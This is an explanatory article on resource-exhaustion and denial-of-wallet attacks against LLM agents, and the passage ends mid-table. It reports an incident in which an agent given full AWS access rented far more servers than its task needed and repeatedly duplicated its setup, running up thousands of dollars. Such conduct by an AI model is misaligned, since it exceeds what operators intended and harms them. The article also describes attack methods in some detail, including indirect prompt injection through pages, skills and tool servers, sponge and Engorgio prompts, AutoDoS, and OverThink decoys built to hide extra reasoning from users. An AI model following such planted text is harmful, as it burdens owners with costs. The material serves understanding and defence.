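# Resource-exhaustion attacks on LLM agents, and how they differ from algorithmic-complexity flaws

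## How an LLM agent spends compute, time and money

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, calls tools such as a web search or a command line, and reads the results until it has finished a task. Each round uses processor time and memory, and usually money. In a resource-exhaustion attack, someone crafts a message, web page or tool result to make the agent use far more of these resources than the task needs. The result may be a large bill, a task that never ends, or a service too busy to answer anyone else (denial of service). This can happen even when every component works as designed. A similar outage can also come from a defect in the software next to the model, such as a parser that takes extremely long to process certain strings, and the two cases look much alike from outside.

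Distinguishing resource-exhaustion attacks from algorithmic-complexity flaws requires some knowledge of how much compute, time and money an agent uses when nobody is attacking it. The agent uses most of these resources to process the same text repeatedly.

### A single model call

A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that each have an integer index in the model's vocabulary. Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, *Pricing*, puts an average 10 kB web page at about 2,500 tokens and a 500 kB research paper at about 125,000, which works out to roughly four bytes per token.

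The model starts a call by reading the whole prompt, a phase called prefill. The hardware can process many prompt tokens in parallel, so reading takes fairly little time per token. Writing is slower because each output token depends on the ones before it. The model has to generate them one at a time, with another pass through the network for each. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives this sequential generation as the reason output tokens have the highest price. The page for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic charges $4 and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, the same ratio of one to five.

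Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers can't see these reasoning tokens, but the tokens still take up room in the context window (the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call) and are billed as output. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, logged about 4,300 sessions of their own daily work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Reasoning made up 36.8 million of the 90.1 million output tokens from Codex.

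The model uses an operation called attention in both reading and writing to compare each token with every earlier token in the context. At every layer, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, which attention uses again for all later tokens. The server stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the entire text with every new token.

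The KV cache saves time but uses memory. For example, a model might have 80 layers and store 8 keys and 8 values per token at each layer, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value. Each token then occupies 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, so a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB.

If running time grows linearly with input size, doubling the input doubles the time. If it grows quadratically, doubling the input quadruples the time. If it grows exponentially, each added character can double the time, and a few dozen characters may be enough to hang a machine. Standard attention is quadratic in context length, since a text of L tokens contains about L²/2 pairs to compare (whether that makes it a flaw is a separate question).

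In practice, other work outweighs the quadratic term until the context is very long. With a KV cache, each additional output token needs only one more row of comparisons, so the work per token grows linearly with the context. Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex wrote about 74 tokens per second when the input was around 12,000 tokens long and about 55 when it was near 185,000. They could only observe the service from outside, and they add that context length alone does not explain the wide spread in speeds they saw at every length.

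A provider runs many requests on the same machine. To produce a token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory. One fetch can serve many requests, so the server processes them in a batch and generates one token for each per pass. Zhu and colleagues credit a system called Orca with the now common practice of rebuilding the batch at every pass, so a waiting request can take the place of a short answer that has finished, even if longer ones are still running. Another system, vLLM, divides KV memory into pages that can be stored anywhere in memory, and lets requests with the same opening text share the pages that hold it.

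Batching also means that one user's requests can slow down another's. All requests on a server share the same memory, so a few very long contexts leave room for fewer others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, therefore measure an agent's load partly by the peak share of KV cache in use and by how much a harmless workload on the same hardware slows down.

### The agent loop

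*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs this cycle. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a failing test. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on the working directory and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call, in effect a request to run the test. The harness runs the test, adds the call and the resulting error message to the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. The model then outputs a call to open a source file, and the harness adds the file to the prompt and sends everything again. The cycle stops when the model outputs a message for the user instead of another tool call.

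The repetition is necessary because the model keeps no state between calls, so each prompt must contain everything the model is to take into account. OpenAI's interface lets a client refer to an earlier response instead of sending it again, but Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option because self-contained requests are simpler to serve and suit customers who forbid OpenAI to store their data. Running the model accounts for much more of the cost than transmission anyway.

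The length of the loop varies widely between requests. In the *TraceLab* sessions, a user's request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, but the median request needed two tool calls and the top one percent needed 113 or more. A typical model call read about 119,000 tokens of earlier text and 875 new tokens, and wrote 214. Over the whole trace, the models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or nearly 300 read for each one written.

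Bai and colleagues found the same imbalance under controlled conditions. They ran eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-round code-reasoning problem, and input tokens made up most of the difference.

An agent's time breaks down differently from its spending. In *TraceLab*, tools took about 60 percent of the response time. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of tool calls but took 85 percent of the total tool time.

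### What n steps cost

A little algebra shows why long tasks are so much dearer than short ones. Let c be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, and let each step add d tokens (the model's tool call plus the tool's result). The first call reads c tokens, the next one c + d, the one after that c + 2d, and call number k reads c + (k − 1)d. Adding up n calls gives

total input = n·c + d·(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2.

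The n·c term comes from repeating the starting prompt and grows linearly with the number of steps. The other term comes from repeating everything added since, and grows with the square of the number of steps. The two terms are equal when n = 1 + 2c/d, and the second is larger for any higher n.

With c = 5,000 and d = 1,000, the crossover comes at step 11. A 10-step task uses 50,000 + 45,000 = 95,000 input tokens, while a 100-step task uses 500,000 + 4,950,000 = 5,450,000, about 57 times as many. These values are modest. When the context grew between steps in *TraceLab*, it grew by about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, and Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens of definitions to the starting prompt.

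Total input tokens grow quadratically with the number of steps, as long as each step adds a roughly constant number of tokens. Bai and colleagues loosely call this "exponential growth of input tokens".

In practice, an agent's context grows unevenly, so total input depends on when each item is added as well as on its size. In a task of n calls, an item of s tokens added after step k is processed again in each of the remaining n − k calls, for a total of s(n − k) input tokens. If an agent fetches a 125,000-token research paper (Anthropic's example) after step 5 of a 30-step task, and nothing removes it, the paper adds 25 × 125,000 = 3,125,000 input tokens.

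### Caching and trimming

Prompt caching is the more important of two techniques that reduce the total. The server keeps the KV cache from one call and reuses it for the next, which works well for agents because each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. Providers pass on part of the saving to customers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input rate for cached input and 1.25 times the normal rate for writing text into the cache. Anthropic also charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input on most of its models, but a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2.

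Applied to the worked example, the GPT-6 Astra rates give these input costs, on the assumption that the cache never misses:

| Steps | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | $0.95 | $0.26 |
| 50 | 1,475,000 | $14.75 | $2.10 |
| 100 | 5,450,000 | $54.50 | $6.65 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 100-step task by a factor of eight, but going from 10 steps to 100 still multiplies the cost by about 26, because the squared term remains, at a tenth of the price. Output costs little by comparison, about $1.07 for 100 steps at 214 tokens per step.

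The sources seem to disagree about what caching achieves. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear instead of quadratic. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, says that caching lowers the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. They are probably counting different things. With a perfect cache, the server computes each token's keys and values only once, so that part of the work is linear in the length of the conversation. But the attention step for every new token still runs over all the old ones, and the server has to keep their keys and values in memory or load them from storage. Re-reading therefore still adds to the bill. At list prices, re-reading cached text, though discounted, made up 59.5 percent of the cost of the *TraceLab* sessions, new or uncached input 29.2 percent, and output 11.2 percent.

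Caches also miss, since a hit requires the new prompt to match the old one exactly from its first token, and a change near the top prevents reuse of everything after it. Bolin reports that Codex once had a bug in which the harness listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which caused cache misses. Cached text also expires, after five minutes or an hour on Anthropic's service, depending on what the customer paid to store it. Zhu and colleagues measured a hit rate of 95.7 percent, but only 19 percent of the tokens that the servers had to read afresh were new. Most of the rest was old text whose cache had expired, often while a human was reading or thinking. The servers did 5.3 times as much prefill as they would have with a cache that never expires.

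Context trimming reduces the token count itself. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter list of items representing what has happened so far, a step known as compaction. If the 100-step task went back to a 5,000-token prompt after every 25 steps, it would read 4 × 425,000 = 1,700,000 tokens instead of 5,450,000, not counting the summaries or the tokens used to make them. A ceiling of L tokens on the context limits the total over n steps to at most n·L, so growth becomes linear again, though still steep. One drawback of compaction is that the shortened prompt no longer matches the cached one. Compaction is also uncommon in ordinary use, occurring in under 10 percent of the *TraceLab* sessions.

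A tool can also lower d by returning less in the first place. Anthropic's web-fetch tool, for example, has a setting that limits how much of a page enters the context.

### Who pays

The person who starts a task has to wait for it and, if the agent is billed by use, pay for it. Bai and colleagues point out that this is true even when the agent fails. Often the user instead pays a flat subscription, and the company that runs the application pays the model provider by the token. A flat price works for chat because a typical user gets through a limited amount of text, but a single agent task has no such natural limit. In *TraceLab*, the median session cost $0.61 at list prices, the average was $9.70, and one session in a hundred cost $178 or more.

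The application's owner may also pay for the tools. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches on top of the tokens, and the search results count as input tokens for the rest of the conversation. All of the application's users also share one quota. OpenAI's lowest paid tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 500,000 tokens per minute. If repeated text counts in full towards that limit, the 100-step task above would use eleven minutes' worth of the quota, and other users would have to wait.

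An organisation that runs a model on its own machines gets no token bill. Zhou and colleagues note that the same cost then appears as energy and hardware. Commercial providers are in that position too, and when they sell flat subscriptions, a heavy task brings in no extra revenue to cover it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, list lower throughput and higher running costs as the harm to providers, and say that the pressure can pass on to users as delay, unstable service and higher charges. Their example involves no attacker at all. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1, they write, heavy traffic and an underestimate of what long reasoning costs together filled the available capacity and disrupted the service. (The source they give for this is a post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so the details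 deserve some caution.)

Costs also vary widely between normal runs. Bai and colleagues ran each of their 500 tasks four times with each model, and the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. One run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. The expensive runs were no more accurate than those of moderate cost, and in them the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. The models also generally used more tokens on tasks that all of them failed than on tasks that all of them solved. An agent that repeats itself and runs up a large bill may therefore be stuck on a hard bug rather than under attack.

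## What makes an input a resource-exhaustion attack

A resource-exhaustion attack has four parts: a resource that can run out, an input that the attacker controls, resource use by the victim that is out of proportion to the attacker's effort, and an intent to use the resource up. The amount spent is not enough to identify an attack, because an agent can run up the same large bill working on a hard bug as it can reading a hostile web page.

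The idea is much older than language models. *Internet Denial-of-Service Considerations* (Handley and Rescorla, 2006) describes how an attacker can exhaust one of the finite resources a network application uses for its intended task, such as memory, processor time, disk space or the permitted number of connections. An agent can also run out of tokens, tool calls and money.

Intent is the hardest part to observe. Handley and Rescorla concede that nobody can tell a sufficiently subtle attack from a "flash crowd", a sudden rush of genuine visitors. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to look for an attacker or a bug, but hardly matters to someone planning capacity. Handley and Rescorla recommend making systems robust to every kind of overload.

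An input can meet all four parts of the definition whether or not the system it targets has a defect. It might hang a badly written parser, or it might lead a correctly working agent through a hundred unnecessary steps.

### Amplification factor and cost ratio

The amplification factor is a task's resource use under attack divided by its resource use without the attack. The cost ratio is the victim's extra cost divided by the attacker's cost. People easily confuse these two measures, which can differ greatly.

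Suppose a shopper asks an agent to compare three laptops, which normally takes 10 steps. One of the pages it reads contains hidden text that sends it off to check many irrelevant details, and it takes 100 steps instead. With the starting prompt, growth per step and GPT-6 Astra prices from the earlier worked example, the amplification factors are:

| Resource | Normal task | Attacked task | Amplification factor |
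|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Cost, with caching | $0.36 | $7.72 | 21 |
| Input tokens | 95,000 | 5,450,000 | 57 |

The same attack has a factor of 10, 21 or 57, so a reported factor means little unless the resource is named with it.

Each visit to the page costs the victim an extra $7.36. If the attacker spent $5 writing and hosting it, the cost ratio is about 1.5 after one visit and about 1,470 after a thousand. The ratio grows because it depends on how many victims visit the page and who pays, as well as on the cost of each task. The amplification factors stay the same because they describe a single task.

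If the attacker types the request directly and pays by the token, the attacker bears the whole cost. On a flat subscription of $20 a month, though, a hundred 100-step tasks cost the company that runs the application $772, about 39 times the fee. The amplification factor is also harder to define for direct requests because there is no original harmless task to compare with, so anyone who reports one has to choose a baseline.

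In network security, "amplification" usually means something closer to the ratio of the resources an attack consumes to those the attacker uses. In Handley and Rescorla's example, an attacker forges the victim's address as the sender of a small query to a DNS server, which looks up internet names. The server then sends the victim a much larger reply.

### Volume, intensity and harm

An attacker can produce the same load with many ordinary requests or a few resource-intensive ones. In the laptop example, one attacked task reads as many input tokens as 57 normal ones.

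Volume attacks show up in the request count and usually require many accounts or machines. Attackers often keep their own costs down by using other people's computers, infected with a virus or worm. Intensity attacks don't need many accounts or machines. *Token Amplification*, a blog post about injected text that raises an agent's costs, points out that a limit on request rate counts a cheap cached answer and an expensive run with several sub-agents as one request each. A page that prolongs each visiting agent's task combines the two methods once enough agents visit it.

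The harm can be an outage, a delay or a bill. In an outage, the service stops answering, perhaps because its memory is full or its quota has run out. A delay may affect only the person whose task has grown, or everyone who shares the server. Unlike the other two, a bill outlasts the attack. Handley and Rescorla distinguish resources that renew themselves, such as processor time, from those that someone has to free up, such as disk space. Money is more like disk space, because the victim gets it back only if the provider agrees to a refund.

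A spending limit can prevent a large bill but let an attacker shut down the service. Handley and Rescorla note that some small websites have hosting contracts that allow a fixed amount of traffic per day, so an attacker can use up the allowance and get the site suspended. If the contract charges for traffic without a limit, the attacker can run up the bill instead, which they call a financial denial of service. An agent's owner faces the same choice between a daily token budget that an attacker can exhaust and a bill with no upper limit.

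A cost attack, also known as denial of wallet, harms the victim by running up their bill. It can succeed even when the service stays up and the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues distinguish "overthinking", in which a model writes far more than is useful but stays on the task and stops normally, from "unbounded drift", in which it loses the task, fails to stop, or both. Drift tends to leave visible signs, such as repeated text or a timeout. Overthinking may produce only a slow, expensive, correct answer, so the user has no reason to complain and a content filter has nothing to block.

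*Token Amplification* illustrates this with a one-cent request that produces a reasonable answer and a $42 bill. The post gives no source for these numbers, so they are best read as hypothetical, but its explanation is sound. The model follows the injected text because it looks like a request for careful work. The harness permits each step because it is within the per-step limits, but nothing limits the total, and the finance department is often the first to notice.

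### How the attacker reaches the agent

The most direct route for an attack is the user's own prompt. This suits an attacker when someone else pays for the agent's usage, as the owner of a public customer-service agent does.

An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, email, support ticket or code repository and waiting for an agent to read them. The attacker needs no account with the victim and may not know who the victim will be. The content can do damage even if the model follows none of the instructions, since a very long document still adds to the input of each later model call, and a slow-loading page still delays the task.

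A tool server is a program, often run by another company, that offers tools to the agent over a network. Whoever controls it writes both the tool descriptions and the results. Extra text in a description lengthens the input to every model call in the task, while extra text in a result lengthens the input only to later calls. A result can also include an instruction to call the tool again.

Users can also install skills, which are packages of written instructions (sometimes with scripts) for a particular kind of job. An agent has more reason to follow a malicious skill than a malicious web page, because the user chose to install the skill. The extra resource use also recurs whenever the agent loads the skill.

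One agent's output may be another's input. Zhang and colleagues describe a laboratory attack called CORBA, in which a prompt sent to just one agent copies itself from agent to agent and keeps the whole group busy with pointless exchanges.

### Four test cases

A user who asks an agent to review every file in a very large codebase may use up a server's capacity and slow down other customers. This is heavy use rather than an attack, because the user wants the result and isn't trying to exhaust the server. The remedy may be a higher price or a queue.

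Suppose an agent keeps retrying after the same error all weekend. The bill may be far out of proportion to the task, but this is an accident because there is no attacker and no hostile input. It would become an attack if someone learned what triggers the loop and set it off on purpose.

The malicious laptop page meets all four conditions. The agent's owner has a finite budget, the attacker wrote the text, the page takes little to produce compared with the damage it can do, and it is meant to prolong the task.

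Running up charges on a stolen key can be theft of service or a resource-exhaustion attack, depending on the thief's purpose. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Attackers took access keys from one of its servers and ran up $14,000 in a single day on Claude models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. The cost ratio in such a case is huge, but if the thief uses the key for real work, the amplification factor is 1, because that work would take the same number of tokens on the thief's own account. This is theft of service, since the thief wants to use the resource and exhausts it only as a side effect. If the thief used tokens merely to hurt the owner, it would be a resource-exhaustion attack, though the victim's invoice would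 look much the same.

Some attacks fall between resource exhaustion and theft of computing. Zhang and colleagues describe LeechHijack, which makes an agent do the attacker's computing during the victim's task while its output still looks normal. The victim's task uses more computing than it should, so the amplification factor is above 1, but the attacker's purpose is to steal computing.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

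Public reports describe many runaway bills and many cases of planted instructions, but very few confirmed attacks in which planted instructions caused a runaway bill. Most of the large bills came from accidents or stolen keys.

*This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the software company Maxio spent $1,000 on one weekend coding session, charged automatically to his card. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ryan_L complained of a bill for several hundred dollars after a single call to the Gemini model ran for more than 37 hours. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, on the same forum, another customer says Google's own app-building agent wrote faulty code that kept calling the model when errors occurred, and blames that code for a June 2026 bill.

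Some articles report larger sums. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* attributes the overspending to an expensive default model and missing safeguards. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* retells one engineer's account of two agents that questioned each other for 11 days. This report has no independent confirmation of that account, so it is weak evidence.

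The closest example to a real attack, from May 2026, began as a mistake. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan DN42, a hobbyist network that imitates the workings of the internet. According to InfoQ, the agent rented five large servers and other equipment, then repeatedly reapplied its setup file, which duplicated everything. AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894. By community estimates, a $5-a-month server would have been enough, which makes the original charge about 1,300 times what the job required.

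But the network's members also tried to waste the agent's resources. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a member's account, describes attempts to use up the agent's paid AWS traffic and to catch it in a "tarpit" meant to trap language models. Those attempts fit the definition, even if the members saw them as a joke or as self-defence. It is unclear how much they added to the bill, which seems to have come mainly from the agent's own choice of servers. Logan Kelly cautions that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements.

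Some of the most alarming figures come from stolen keys. *Token Amplification* cites charges of $46,000 in a day on Bedrock and $82,000 in 48 hours on a leaked Gemini key as proof that the danger is real. Both are cases of credential abuse, so they show how fast someone can spend money on a model, but not that injected text has ever caused such a bill.

Planted text is easy to find. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. Of these, 8,469 were requests for garbage, such as random strings, repeated nonsense or enough text to fill the context window. One template for repeating a fixed string indefinitely appeared 1,023 times on 1,018 hosts. At least 733 of those hosts must have come from the scanning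 services, since the general web crawl found injections on only 285 hosts, so the count is weak evidence of how common the template is on ordinary websites.

Most of the injected text came from the site operators themselves, and the main targets were crawlers and scrapers. The host counts imply that at least 1,299 of the 2,042 hosts carried both requests for garbage and instructions to protect personal information. Many of these operators probably want to keep bots away and don't care what the bot's owner pays. If an operator does mean to waste a scraper's resources, the input is still a resource-exhaustion attack, even though the motive is defensive.

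The instructions seldom worked in tests. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models given the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the input kept the page's structure. The trials did not establish how a successful injection would affect a deployed agent.

In *Fooling AI Agents*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page with an instruction to repeat one word millions of times, which it rates as minor resource exhaustion. Another page had a command that makes a computer start copies of a process until it runs out of capacity, which Unit 42 rates as critical. Unit 42 bases these ratings on what the attacker seems to want, because it has limited visibility into which injections succeed.

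Google researchers found a site that lures AI readers to a second page, which streams text endlessly and never finishes loading. They suggest the site's author may hope to waste resources or cause timeouts. They judged the injections they found to be mostly unsophisticated, often experiments or pranks. However, the number in their malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

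None of these surveys documents a deployed agent that obeyed such text and ran up a large bill, perhaps partly because modest attacks are hard to detect. The normal runs that Bai and colleagues measured varied about twofold in cost, so a page that only doubled the cost of a task would not stand out.

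## Inputs that lengthen a single model response

The cost added by a hostile input is hard to determine from an incident report, but researchers can measure it in the laboratory by running the same task with and without the input. The simplest experiments involve a single model call. An attacker can make that call more expensive by supplying text that takes more work to process, delaying the token that ends the output, or drawing out the reasoning before the answer.

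Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the reply, like any customer of a commercial service.

### Sponge examples

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Sponge Examples*, searched for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. They tested image and language models with two search methods. One is a genetic algorithm, which starts from a pool of random inputs, keeps those that take the most energy or time to process, and repeatedly combines and alters them. Müller and Quiring (2024) explain in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* that this method works without access to the model. The other method follows the model's gradients (the calculated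 effect of each small change), so it needs white-box access.

With images, the attack undoes a hardware optimisation. Many of the numbers a network computes internally are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a sponge input reduces the number of zeros, so the chip performs more operations. The attacker can at most cancel the energy saving, which limits the damage.

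Language models give an attacker more room to increase computation, because the number of characters typed doesn't fix the number of input tokens or the length of the output. Strange strings can take far more tokens than ordinary English of the same length. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, describe the sponge attack on older translation-style models as packing many tokens into one input, which gives the part of the model that writes the output more to process. They consider this ineffective against most current language models, which don't have separate parts for reading input and writing output. Current models still need some additional computation to process extra input tokens.

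The abstract of *Sponge Examples* reports inputs that increased energy use by 10 to 200 times and worked on ordinary processors, graphics processors (GPUs) and a simulated special-purpose chip. A summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* claims that confusing inputs slowed language systems by more than 100 times. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) recounts a test in which a single input to a commercial translation service raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to several seconds. These results concern systems from around 2020, so they are evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of its size today.

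### Delaying the end of the output

A language model stops writing when it outputs an end-of-sequence token, to which it assigns some probability at each step. If that probability were a constant p, the average output would be 1/p tokens long. Reducing p from 1/200 to 1/2,000 would lengthen the average output from 200 tokens to 2,000. With a maximum output length of L tokens, the average becomes (1 − (1 − p)^L)/p, or about 1,740 tokens for p = 1/2,000 and L = 4,096.

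The probability p of the end token is tiny in the middle of a sentence and high after a complete answer, so an attack has to keep it low where the model would normally stop. Zhang and colleagues trace the approach to two attacks on machine translation, TranSlowDown and NMTSloth. In both, small changes to a sentence delayed the end token until the output approached its maximum length.

*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) applies the same idea to general language models. The attacker uses gradients to search for a prompt that minimises the probability of the end token. These prompts look like strings of unrelated words and fragments. The targets were open-weight models, from GPT-2 and a 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT to LLaMA-30B, and chat models such as Vicuna and ChatGLM. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Li and colleagues point out that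 the search needs the probability of each token, which popular commercial interfaces typically don't reveal.

*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated method, AutoDoS, that does not use this information. AutoDoS expands a simple question into a tree of more detailed ones, turns the tree into a prompt that calls for a very long reply, and refines the prompt over several rounds. An added element called a Length Trojan helps the prompt get past defences. The researchers tried their prompts on at least 11 models and report that one prompt could work on several of them.

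In tests, AutoDoS increased response time by a factor of more than 250. The replies were not necessarily 250 times longer, because requests on a busy server wait for each other, and delay can grow much faster than output. AutoDoS also doesn't need to prevent the model from stopping, so Zhang and colleagues class it as overthinking in their survey, and Engorgio as unbounded drift.

### Decoy problems in retrieved text

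Reasoning models give an attacker another way to lengthen the output, because they reason for longer on some questions than on others. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) plant a decoy problem in a web page or document that an application will retrieve. The model solves the decoy in its hidden reasoning before answering the user's question, so the user sees a normal answer and the application's owner pays for the extra tokens. Algorithmic-complexity attacks on ordinary software inspired the method.

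The attacker must control some text that the application reads and have black-box access to the target model or a similar one. The attacker first chooses a type of decoy problem. Averaged over three models, Sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 1,464 for a set of quantum problems, so the problems that are hardest for people did not use the most tokens. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the best decoys have many small steps that a model can check, because each check can prompt the model to go back and try again. Most of their experiments used Markov decision processes, which involve calculating the long-run value of choices with partly random outcomes.

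The attacker then improves the decoy by running each candidate several times and scoring it by the average logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, which reduces the influence of occasional very long runs. A language model writes new variants from a sample of the high-scoring decoys, and the process repeats. The planted text must also give the target model a plausible reason to solve the decoy without mentioning it in the answer.

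Kumar and colleagues tested a general-purpose decoy on nine reasoning models, with 350 questions from three sets. SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA has questions about facts that may change, and MuSR has longer puzzles in three categories. OpenAI's o1 had some of the largest increases:

| Questions | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Added tokens | Amplification factor |
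|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 7,280 | 46 |
| FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 6,580 | 13 |
| MuSR, object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 6,600 | 10 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6,360 | 6 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6,410 | 6 |

The amplification factor varies from 6 to 46, even though o1 uses about 7,000 tokens on the decoy whatever the user asks. The factor of 46 mostly reflects how little reasoning a SQuAD question needs. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, 7,000 tokens would cost 35 cents, which would add up to $350,000 for a free service that answered a million such questions.

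Other models were less affected. DeepSeek-R1 went from 440 to 600 tokens on the team-allocation puzzles, about a third more. Accuracy rose or fell by a few percentage points on most tasks, but some drops were larger. For example, Claude 3.7 fell from 80 to 66 percent on the murder mysteries.

A decoy written to fit the surrounding text can lengthen the model's reasoning further. The most effective decoys of this kind led GPT-5 to use 15,500 reasoning tokens on FreshQA questions. Kumar and colleagues report this as a 27.7-fold increase over a baseline of 560 tokens, but their results for the same experiment also list a baseline of 640, which would make the increase 24-fold. The same kind of decoy raised DeepSeek-R1's token use from 550 to 12,800, but R1's accuracy fell from 90 to 80 percent and traces of the decoy appeared in some answers.

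An attacker who can't query the target can develop the decoy on another model, with mixed results. Text tuned on o1 made DeepSeek-R1 use 12 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, while text tuned on o1-mini made o1 use only 2.9 times as many. Lowering the model's reasoning-effort setting reduced the number of tokens used under attack, but not the proportional increase. The attack raised o1's usage from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, a factor of 14, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort, a factor of about 13.

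*CODE* (2026) develops a related attack on applications that answer questions from a document collection. The attacker plants documents that contain contradictions, and the model uses extra tokens trying to resolve them.

### Coding agents and models from 2026

The most recent version of *OverThink* includes coding agents and several models from 2026. Kumar and colleagues put decoys into README files (a project's introductory notes), source code and skills, then asked agents for small programs such as a blackjack game. The table compares normal runs with runs in which the decoy was in a skill, usually the most effective place:

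| Agent and model | Visible output tokens, normal → attacked | Reasoning tokens, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 2,657 → 9,929 | 186 → 795 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 2,495 → 10,545 | 225 → 622 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 182 → 389 | 722 → 9,175 |

All the resulting programs passed their tests. OpenCode had the largest increase in reasoning, 12.7 times. (The abstract claims up to 17 times for coding agents, but the detailed results contain no average that high.)

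Kumar and colleagues conclude that Claude Code was more robust, with a negligible increase when the decoy was in a README file or in code. Its reasoning tokens rose by factors of only 1.4 and 1.1, respectively, but its other output more than doubled, from 2,495 tokens to 6,464 and 5,314. Agents sometimes wrote an extra program to solve the decoy instead of working it out in their reasoning. Providers charge for both kinds of output, so counting only reasoning tokens underestimates the attack's cost.

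Images had a smaller effect. Adding irrelevant visual details and foreign-language labels to pictures of everyday objects made reasoning 1.5 times as long for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times for GPT-5 and 2.7 times for Kimi K2.6. The test used only 15 altered images.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But they give no figure for Fable 5 without the attack, so it may simply reason at greater length about everything. The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed. GPT-5 used more tokens than o3-mini on the attacked FreshQA questions (3,610 against 2,180), but fewer on SQuAD (2,940 against 4,900). These results establish that decoys still worked on some models from 2026, but not that models are becoming more vulnerable.

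### Longer reasoning without a decoy

A decoy fails if the model recognises it as irrelevant. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtendAttack*, avoid this by building the extra work into the question. They replace some of its characters with numeric codes, which the model has to convert back before it can understand what to do. This black-box method requires no search, because a simple program can encode any text. They compared it with a general-purpose *OverThink* decoy on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench, and on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The average output lengths for OpenAI's o3, in tokens, were:

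| Task | Normal | With decoy | With encoded question | Time, normal → encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 769 | 951 | 2,153 | 17 → 36 s |
| BigCodeBench | 1,590 | 1,971 | 3,355 | 37 → 69 s |
| AIME 2024 | 8,571 | 9,275 | 11,798 | 377 → 451 s |
| AIME 2025 | 9,992 | 9,339 | 13,630 | 329 → 491 s |

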